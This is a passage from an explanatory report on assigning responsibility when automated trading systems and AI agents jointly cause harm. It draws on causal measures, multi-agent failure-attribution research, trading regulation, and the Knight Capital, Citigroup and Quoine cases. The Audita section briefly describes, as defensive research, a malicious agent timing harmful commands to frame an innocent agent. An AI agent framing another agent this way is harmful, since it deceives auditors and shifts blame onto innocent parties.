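| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Share of units sold | 7/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1 |

The degree of responsibility depends only on the easiest way to make an act decisive, while the Shapley value counts all the ways. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) points out that a smallest-change measure can therefore assign more responsibility to a component that matters in one situation than to one that matters in hundreds of slightly more remote situations. The Shapley value's weakness is that it averages over sequences that never happened. If C's order arrived after the crash, C still gets 1/6 unless someone changes the model.

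Shapley shares also depend heavily on the threshold:

| Market crashes if sales exceed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 47 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 50 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If the crash threshold is 44, any two of the agents can cause a crash, but if it is 50, only A and B together can. Nobody knows nearly this precisely how much selling the E-mini market could have absorbed on 6 May 2010.

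Even with a known threshold, none of these numbers is enough to determine who ought to pay, because none of them depends on what the agents were allowed to do. Suppose A was making a legitimate hedge, as the mutual fund was, while B broke an exchange rule that limited it to 10 units. If B had obeyed the rule, sales would have been 60 and the market would still have crashed. Or suppose A was careless and should have sold only 20 units. Sales would then have been 65, which would also have crashed the market, so A's carelessness made no difference to the outcome even though its selling was decisive.

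Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. Halpern's later versions of the model allow for norms, so a seat belt that met the legal standard but broke in an extreme crash need not count as a cause of death. But someone has to supply the norm, and when operators who all followed their rules are in dispute, they usually disagree about the norm itself.

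### The records a calculation needs

For a real event, an investigator needs to know what each agent did, when, and what information it had at the time. They also need to know what each agent would have done if the others had acted differently.

In 2010 no single database tracked orders across US stock exchanges. The SEC proposed one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, within three weeks of the flash crash and adopted a rule for it in 2012. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. Brokers and exchanges report every order in listed shares and options, and every change, cancellation, transfer and trade. The system links these reports into a history of each order.

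Brokers have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two brokers' clocks can differ by up to a tenth of a second. That difference can matter when the sequence of orders determines who counts as a cause. Just before CME's pause in 2010, about 390 E-mini contracts were traded in a tenth of a second. The trail also leaves out futures, including the E-mini, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine it with CME's records.

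The system's budget for 2025 was about $250 million, several times the original estimates. That February, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. In July, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for sharing the cost between exchanges and brokers. Like the trading records of 2010, the trail cannot show what the programs would have done if others had acted differently.

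### Tracing failures in teams of language-model agents

Agents built on language models leave a different kind of record because they pass instructions and results to one another in words. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether an automated method can find the mistake that made a team of agents fail by reading the team's log. Experts labeled the decisive error in each of its 184 logs of failed tasks. The decisive error is defined by a but-for test as the step whose correction would have turned failure into success, or the earliest such step if there are several.

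Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best methods in the original study identified the right agent only 53.5 percent of the time and the right step only 14.2 percent.

Newer methods trace how information moves through the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one that works backward from the wrong answer to the steps that fed into it, and separately searches for loops in which agents repeat themselves. It then picks at most four suspects and uses a language model to judge whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. The method found the right step in 32.8 percent of the benchmark's 58 hand-built cases and 50 percent of the other 126. Without the search for loops, its accuracy on those 126 cases fell to 33.3 percent.

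*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks the points where one agent uses another's work. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the mistake. Tracing the information to its source would lead back to the program, which gave the right answer, so the method also checks whether each agent used its source faithfully.

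The tracing method found the decisive step in 31 percent of the hand-built cases and 54 percent of the rest, or about 86 of the 184 logs. Guo and colleagues also gave the same underlying model each whole log and asked for the decisive step, and it got about 77 right. Much of the improvement since 2025 therefore seems to come from better models rather than better tracing methods.

Planted errors are far easier to find than natural ones, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to what an investigator could expect after a real accident. The method found 80.9 percent of the planted errors in a newer set of logs from Magentic-One, the system behind the hand-built cases. Guo and colleagues had removed fields from the raw logs that revealed the location of the error in 636 of 811 runs.

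Some studies also give credit for near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a second score that counts a guess as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the correct one. That score is useful to an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but less useful in a lawsuit, where the next step may belong to another company's agent.

A deeper problem is that these benchmarks usually allow only one culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces expert-labeled cases that allow several views of the same failure. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 percent of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and a different agent was labeled as the culprit.

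The agents on each team in these tests also share a task and a log, unlike agents that belong to competing firms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that failures can emerge between different organizations' agents, beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. A single organization's logs are unlikely to cover these failures either.

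### Running an event again without the suspected cause

Du and Chen designed a system, Audita, to supply both the records and the calculation. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. Audita seals the messages into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, it first rules out commands that did not affect the outcome, such as an order that arrived after the crash. It grades the rest using a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, then reruns the event without each suspected cause to check that the risk of harm falls.

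In the three-agent example, this version treats B and C together as one cause, since removing both leaves sales of 35. An agent's share is 1 divided by the sum of the number of acts in the cause and the number of other variables held fixed. This again gives A a share of 1 and B and C shares of 1/2 each.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Its average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language-model judges always named someone, even with "none" as an option.

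The comparison favors Audita somewhat, because Du and Chen measured error against Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, adjusted for breaches of duty, so correct Shapley shares would count as errors. On the original Who&When logs, which can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent only 40.8 percent of the time, no better than an ordinary language-model judge.

Its guarantees depend on three assumptions:

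- **Exact replay.** The auditor must be able to run the same models with the same settings and get identical results. Even processing several requests at once can change the rounding of numbers enough to spoil this. With models that a company runs on its own servers, the auditor can usually offer only statistical evidence.
- **A complete channel.** Agents must influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination elsewhere, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. Trading agents influence one another mainly through prices, so the record would have to include the order book.
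- **Safe keys.** Nobody may steal an agent's signing key, although the rightful holder may be malicious.

Each additional suspect command doubles the calculation time. The calculation takes one second for about eight commands, so it would take about four minutes for sixteen and 136 years for forty.

Audita separates involvement in a harm from culpability for it, and Du and Chen show why this is necessary. A malicious agent can adopt a policy of sending a harmful command only if an innocent agent's message appears, which makes that message a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 tests, this and a similar attack always raised the innocent agent's involvement to the maximum, but Audita never found that agent culpable. Du and Chen proved that Audita cannot find an agent culpable unless the agent's own recorded conduct broke a registered duty.

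That protection also limits what Audita can do about emergent harm. If A, B and C broke no duty, it would report that all three were involved and none was culpable. The result depends on the duties someone registered beforehand. When Du and Chen varied only the standard of conduct, findings of culpability changed in 69.8 percent of incidents. They describe the output as evidence for courts and insurers to consider, not as a division of legal liability.

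### When the shares cannot add up

Better records help only if an acceptable division of responsibility exists. The theorem by Tibebu and Shemtaga shows that for some loops of people and AI agents, no division can give shares only to contributors, keep each share within that party's foresight, and make the shares add up to 1.

The proof is short. For each AI agent, multiply the fraction of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve by a measure, from 0 to 1, of how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. Call the lowest result in the loop *L*. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − *L*. Since no share can exceed foresight, *n* participants can carry at most *n*(1 − *L*) between them. People outside the loop carry nothing, because they did not contribute. The shares must add up to 1, which is impossible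 if

*L* > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three participants, the limit on *L* is about 0.67. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's trading example, *L* is 0.621, so the participants can carry shares totaling up to 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If *L* rises to 0.70, their shares can total only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. These figures are illustrative. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems but did not measure autonomy in any system in use.

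Some real systems do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires at least one person in the loop, so it does not cover loops made up only of programs. It also requires a fixed pattern of who influences whom, but agents on an open platform may meet new counterparties every day. Finally, it requires feedback that dies down, so it does not cover runaway loops, which can do the most damage. The booksellers' prices grew by 27 percent a round, so their loop would fall outside the theorem even with a person in it. The selling loop of 6 May also falls outside it if each contract changed hands more than about eleven times a minute.

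The claim about foresight is also open to question. Someone may know nothing about an AI agent's beliefs and still foresee a crash if crashes are common in that kind of market. One of the bounds in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the bound in the main proof does not. The theorem seems to need to assume as well that the outcome is rare.

Courts do not cap a defendant's share of responsibility at the probability of harm they could have foreseen. Under the theorem's rule, an operator who could have foreseen a 5 percent chance of a crash could bear at most 5 percent of the responsibility. In negligence law, a 5 percent risk of a serious crash may be enough to require precautions, and an operator who failed to take them could be liable for the whole loss.

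## When a firm is liable for failing to control its own system

Financial regulators require each firm that sends automated orders to test, limit and supervise its own system, and they punish firms that do this badly. The regulator has to prove that a firm's precautions were inadequate, but not how much of any price movement the firm caused, so it can often avoid dividing up responsibility for a market's fall. Similarly, driving with defective brakes is an offense even on an empty road. However, a fine does not by itself compensate victims.

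### What the American and European rules require

Before 2010, some American brokers let customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name without passing through the broker's own checks. The SEC ended this practice, known as naked access, by adopting the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. As the SEC summarized it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of range. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

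The controls must be "reasonably designed," so a broker does not automatically breach the rule when a bad order gets through. The rule is therefore closer to negligence than to strict liability, although the SEC does not have to prove that anyone suffered damage.

Article 17 of MiFID II, a 2014 EU directive on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out the details, and Britain kept these rules after it left the EU.

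| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from the live market, set limits on its orders and positions, and have a person chosen by senior management authorize it |
| Before each order | Block orders outside set prices, values and volumes, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on |
| During trading | Have both the trader and an independent risk team monitor the algorithm, with alerts within five seconds |
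| In an emergency | Cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately |
| Every year | Test whether the systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, and have senior management approve a report on them |

A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, was responsible for each order. It has to record who made each important software change and who approved it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has advised that a single decision should be enough for the emergency stop to withdraw every order.

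The European standard goes further than the American rule by requiring a firm's testing to ensure that its algorithm does not "contribute to disorderly trading conditions" and keeps working effectively in a stressed market. This matters for emergent harm because an algorithm could fail the requirement even if every order it sent was intentional and within the firm's credit limits.

### Knight Capital's old code

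Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a program for small investors' orders, and Knight added new code to its order router so that its customers could take part. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The new code reused a software switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. The function originally counted shares traded so that it would stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

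A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because the mechanism for stopping it no longer worked. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

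The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The SEC treated Knight's missing safeguards, rather than the technician's slip, as the breach. It objected that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no written procedure requiring a second person to check new code. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions built up at an even pace, Knight passed that limit within the first second. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error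 with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Some of the breaches were in Knight's paperwork. Its written description of its controls was incomplete, and its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC dated Knight's violation from July 2011, more than a year before the incident. Between then and the incident, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data for live trading, and it fixed only that problem.

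The SEC described the effect on other traders in one paragraph. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the volume. As a result, some investors received worse prices and others better ones. The SEC did not estimate their gains and losses or separate Knight's effect on prices from other programs' reactions, because none of the breaches depended on either.

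The SEC still considered causation, but only inside the firm. It argued that a simple double-check of the new code could have averted the incident. This but-for question is much easier than those about the flash crash, because the answer depends on what was on Knight's own servers, not on how thousands of other traders would have behaved.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the rule. Knight's trading loss was nearly forty times the fine, so it gave the firm a far stronger reason to improve its controls. A firm whose program mainly harms other people has no such loss, so a fine may be its main reason to be careful.

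### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader on Citigroup's London desk wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of share-index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order system created a basket of $444 billion.

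The trader checked the total in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the price of the index. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the system multiplied by −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. A window then appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all those that could be overridden. The trader then clicked "OK" in the next window, which correctly gave the remaining total as about $196 billion.

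| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after limits that the trader could not override | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm's system | 284 | $189 billion |
| Still available to trade after automatic suspensions | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, as Citigroup expected. The trader noticed the error while checking the desk's exposure and cancelled the orders about fourteen minutes after entering them, before most of the basket reached the market. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

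The team that usually monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it missed the alerts. Its staff called other desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling, but did not at first connect the fall to their own firm. A second monitoring team emailed a warning twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

The FCA considered the lack of a hard limit on a basket's total value the most important breach. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since May 2013, and it would have stopped the entire order. In March 2020, when the Covid pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup also loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved 5 percent after the order arrived. It raised the threshold to 15 percent and did not review it again until after the incident.

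The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, brought a parallel case against Citigroup. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers failings from April 2018 to May 2022, including 985 times traders changed a limit on order values without the required approval. The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The two fines totalled £61.6 million (Mondo Visione, *The UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited (CGML)*, 2024).

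Both regulators wrote that the sales coincided with the fall in share prices, but did not state that the sales caused it. They did not need to, because a possible contribution is enough under the rules, which require a firm to prevent its systems from working in a way that "may create or contribute to a disorderly market."

The market fall did increase the fine, although the FCA never said Citigroup had caused it. The FCA listed the fall among its reasons for rating the breach at the second-highest of five levels of seriousness, so the calculation started at 15 percent of the £480.8 million in revenue that desks using the order system had earned since May 2013. The FCA then took off 45 percent, mainly for Citigroup's improvements and cooperation, and another 30 percent for settling early, which left £27.8 million. Most people would probably accept counting the fall against Citigroup after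 such a large error, but this would be harder to justify if a firm's orders had been intentional and many others had sold at the same time.

### When every firm's controls are sound

Citigroup added the missing limit eleven days after the incident and set it at $4 billion. A trader who deliberately sold $1.4 billion of shares on a quiet morning would be well within that limit, and the market might react similarly. Knight and Citigroup both sent orders that nobody at either firm wanted, so a regulator could easily identify what the controls should have stopped, but an emergent harm may involve no such orders.

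On 6 May 2010 the mutual fund group meant to make its sale, the high-frequency traders stayed within their usual limits, and the firms that stopped trading followed their own precautions. The Market Access Rule did not yet exist, and it does not cover futures such as the E-mini. Even if a similar rule had applied to everyone that day, a regulator would probably have found no erroneous orders or broken credit limits among the main participants.

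The European standard would have given a regulator more grounds for a case. If the fund's algorithm ignored price, as the CFTC and SEC staffs believed, the regulator could have argued that it was unsuitable for a stressed market. If the algorithm slowed down as prices fell, as Nanex maintained, that argument would have been much weaker. The standard also requires a firm to be able to shut down its algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. Each firm that paused on 6 May could probably have shown that the market would cope without it, because testing one firm at a time would not have revealed the effect of many pausing at once.

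Trading limits have the same weakness. Suppose a market can absorb sales of 10,000 contracts, and ten funds each limit themselves to 3,500. Two funds can sell their full amount safely, but a third would take the total to 10,500. A limit of 1,000 would be safe even if all ten sold together, but it would block a harmless sale of 3,500 on a day when the other nine did nothing. No fund can set the right limit without knowing what the others will do. An exchange can see more of the trading than any one fund can, which is one reason for circuit breakers that apply to everyone.

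### Testing against other firms' agents

Regulators could respond by extending the duty to test. They might require a firm to run its agent in a simulation against programs like those it is likely to meet. A firm that skipped the test would then be in breach even if its agent worked exactly as designed. Such a test could have prevented the bookselling incident. Bordeebook would not have needed to know the other seller's exact formula, because prices would have started to rise out of control within a few rounds against any simulated competitor that set its price slightly below bordeebook's.

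American regulators received similar advice soon after the flash crash. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues' *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) urged the CFTC to impose supervisory duties on brokers that send algorithmic orders to an exchange. Firms would have to show that they had carefully evaluated how an algorithm would behave in several volatile scenarios. The committee also questioned whether an algorithm for large orders should ever sell far below the current price without pausing for a person to review it. Requiring such a pause would have set a design standard for algorithms like the mutual fund's, whatever other programs were in the market.

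The CFTC proposed its own rules, Regulation Automated Trading, in December 2015 and revised them in 2016. The rules would have required firms trading their own money by algorithm to register, and would have imposed risk controls before each trade, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records commenters' objections that the rules were too prescriptive, could duplicate existing controls, and would cost more than they were worth.

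On 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop the proposal, according to the futures industry trade association's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). They instead proposed three principles for exchanges, which the CFTC adopted that December. Akin Gump's *CFTC Proposes Electronic Trading Principles in Lieu of Reg AT* (2020) explains that exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, have their own controls on orders, and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The CFTC stressed that an exchange would not be strictly liable for a disruption that happened despite its controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*.

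In the American futures market, where the 2010 crash began, a trading firm's duties concerning its algorithms come mostly from the exchange's rules. This can help prevent emergent harm, because an exchange can see everybody's orders. But it also gives the CFTC fewer grounds to charge a firm that has obeyed the exchange.

European rules come closer to requiring tests of interaction, but the specific tests are narrow. One checks that an algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's system for matching buyers and sellers. Another, an annual stress test, doubles the volume of messages and trades, which would show whether a firm's computers could handle a busy day, but not whether its algorithm would sell faster because other programs were reselling the same contracts. The European Commission's standard does not explicitly require a firm to test against other firms' algorithms, but a regulator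 could argue that the general duty to avoid contributing to disorderly trading implies such a test, at least when the firm could easily have foreseen the interaction.

The PRA has already applied a version of this reasoning within a single firm. It criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them, a test that could have exposed gaps between their controls. Citigroup could have run that test because it controlled all the systems. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret from one another and change them often, so a test across firms would have to use imitations of other firms' algorithms. If a firm tested against a reasonable variety of imitations and its system then encountered a rival's algorithm unlike any of them, a regulator would have no breach to punish.

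### AI models and accountable managers

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026, gives non-binding guidance on how existing duties apply to trading algorithms that use AI. It notes that neither MiFID II nor the technical standard specifically addresses AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk. But the existing rules cover any program that decides the timing, price or size of an order, even if a person approves each order before it goes out.

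ESMA says a trading firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules and must be able to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The regulator therefore does not have to divide responsibility among the companies in the AI supply chain. The trading firm can still try to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract.

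Testing a model once is not enough if the model later changes. ESMA recommends that firms consider new tests after they retrain a machine-learning component, replace a data feed or start trading in a new market. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. Its list of examples, which it calls incomplete, does not include changes in the algorithms that other firms use, though these could affect an agent's behavior as much as retraining would.

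Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and their compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. A general understanding of a language model is not nearly enough to predict its orders. Limits outside the model are more dependable because they work even if nobody understands why it placed an order. ESMA expects firms to have limits that traders cannot override. It also expects them to check that the small orders an algorithm sends do not add up to more than the original order, which would have stopped Knight's router.

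The rules also identify people who can be asked to explain what happened. The European standard requires someone chosen by senior management to authorize each algorithm, and the American rule requires the chief executive's certificate. However, the SEC's order against Knight and the two British notices against Citigroup penalized only the firms. In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing framework. That framework includes a regime under which the FCA can discipline a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. If several firms' AI agents caused a crash together but every firm had met its duties, the FCA would have no grounds under this regime to discipline their managers.

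## Whose knowledge and intent count when only programs interacted

Regulators fined Knight Capital and Citigroup for weak controls without proving that anyone at either firm had known what its system was doing. Other legal rules depend on what a person knew, intended or agreed to. A court may cancel a contract if one side knew that the other had made a serious mistake, and competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices. Such rules are fairly easy to apply when someone uses a program to carry out a plan. Navinder Sarao's emails about spoofing, for example, showed that he had done so. The rules are much harder to apply when programs interact without their owners watching.

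### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also did about 98 percent of the market-making on it, through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have warned Quoine's staff was off.

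Over the next six days the old orders ran out. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange's software used the standing orders to calculate whether they could repay. With so few orders left, its calculation around midnight on 19 April showed that they might be unable to repay. The software then bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, however high that was.

B2C2, an English trading firm, ran a program that based its prices on the twenty best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had foreseen that it might sometimes find too few orders to work with. To keep it running, he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. The program offered ether at 10 bitcoin or just under, and the exchange's software bought it for customers. In thirteen trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether,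 worth some 12 bitcoin at the market price, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's own terms described a filled order as "irreversible."

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defense was that the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 could not take advantage of it. Singapore law has two versions of this defense. Under the common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules that courts developed to prevent injustice, a court can cancel the contract if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

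Nobody at B2C2 knew about the midnight trades until the morning. If the court had asked only what people knew when the trades were made, no one who traded by program could be found to have known of a mistake, however obvious. Quoine asked the court to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the deal. Four of the five judges rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without such a meeting and had not bargained for a last look at the terms.

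The majority instead worked backward from the trades to what the programmer knew. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. B2C2's program could only do what Boonen had written it to do, so the relevant knowledge was his. The judges asked whether he had written the fallback price knowing, or when he should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake.

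The judges considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and anything that he or whoever was running it learned before the trades took place. Someone who discovers a fault and leaves a program running to profit from it therefore can't defend themselves by showing that the code was written innocently.

Boonen passed this test. He first set the fallback at "a very high number," then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had not thought about customers trading with borrowed ether and did not know about the password problem. The majority wrote that he would have needed to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to foresee the trades.

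The judges also found that the customers' mistake was of the wrong kind, because it concerned the circumstances and not a term of the contract. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. They had not misunderstood the price, since both programs had dealt at the prices their instructions produced. B2C2 won but was left with a claim for damages, because the trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself. The bitcoin had risen so much in value that handing it over would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

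### The dissenting judge's test

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them and of the state of the market. He thought the best evidence in the case was B2C2's own reaction, an email Boonen sent to Quoine at 6:15 a.m. with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown." The majority treated the email as irrelevant because he sent it after the trades.

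Mance objected that the majority's approach required Boonen either to predict the particular fault or to believe that every possible trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. A human trader who receives an absurd offer compares it with the market at that moment. Mance saw no reason to omit that comparison because the parties had used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords." He would have applied equity, which would let a court refuse to cancel a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the goods. B2C2's program had in fact sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before the reversal, but nobody argued that this should prevent cancellation.

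Mance's result seems fairer. The majority's test also mildly discourages programmers from thinking about why anyone would accept their more extreme offers, though a court could still find that they should have known. But Mance's test works best when the error is as obvious as a price 250 times too high. On the afternoon of the flash crash, many people bought shares at 10 or 20 percent below their earlier price, and a reasonable trader could not have told which of those sales were mistakes.

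A fixed price threshold avoids much of this uncertainty. American exchanges used one to cancel the most extreme flash-crash trades, without asking what any buyer knew. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value," but all five judges agreed that the warning was not part of its contract with B2C2.

### Programs that learn

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own."

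Determinism is a poor dividing line. A trained neural network that no longer changes and makes no random choices also gives the same output for the same input, yet nobody can work out its future prices by reading its code. The majority's method depends instead on a programmer who chose a rule and can explain why. Boonen could explain the figure of 10, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model could not explain a price that a customer's agent quoted, and would probably not know that the customer traded ether.

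For such an agent, a court could look at the operator's instructions, since the majority referred to "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer. The instructions would count against an operator who told an agent to look for faulty exchanges, but probably not against one who told an agent to maximize profit, if the agent then found by trial and error that very high offers sometimes sell during a breakdown. If the operator saw such sales in a weekly report and did nothing, though, that knowledge would count against it at the next breakdown under the majority's longer time frame.

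Agents built on language models raise another problem because they often write out their reasoning. Suppose an agent noted before a trade that the other side's system appeared to be broken, and no human read the note. A court would often treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, but a program is not an employee. Under the majority's approach, the note might show only how the operator had set up the agent. Under Mance's approach, it would be powerful evidence because it would record the facts from which a reasonable trader would have recognized the mistake.

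### The UN's model law

In July 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a model law on automated contracting that covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. The overview of enactments that the commission issued in September covers model laws only up to 2022, so it does not show whether any country has enacted this one (UNCITRAL, 2026).

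Article 7 sets out how to attribute an automated system's action to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The official guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It describes automated systems as tools without a will of their own, so an operator could not disown a contract by blaming its automated agent.

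This would be straightforward for B2C2's sales but harder for the purchases, because Quoine's software made them for customers who knew nothing about them. Article 7 does not change the ordinary law on acting for someone else, so a court would still have to examine the exchange's terms.

Attribution also doesn't determine liability. An action can belong to an operator who is nevertheless allowed to escape its consequences, and Article 8, which countries may leave out, provides one way to do so. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, one party cannot rely on an automated action by the other if two conditions hold:

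1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The party relying on the action knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The customers in the Singapore case could probably meet the first condition, since one of them testified that it never contemplated trades at such prices. Whether the second is met depends on when a court judges B2C2's knowledge, because B2C2 knew nothing at midnight but had recognized a breakdown by 6:15 a.m. The guide specifies that a court should judge the first party's expectations as of the time of the action, but it does not specify a time for judging the other party's knowledge. The majority and Mance could therefore have had much the same disagreement under Article 8.

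The drafters considered a separate rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it, which resembles the majority's approach in Singapore. The drafters left the question to judges because national laws differ so much.

Companies can settle some of these questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of May. Such terms can help only parties who have a contract with each other, and a hotel guest has none with the rival hotels whose software may have influenced the price of the room.

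### Why matching a rival's price is usually legal

Competition law generally forbids agreements between rivals but does not forbid high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on the subject, applies only when there is a contract, combination or conspiracy. European Union law also covers "concerted practices," in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. In both systems a firm may watch its competitors and respond to them independently.

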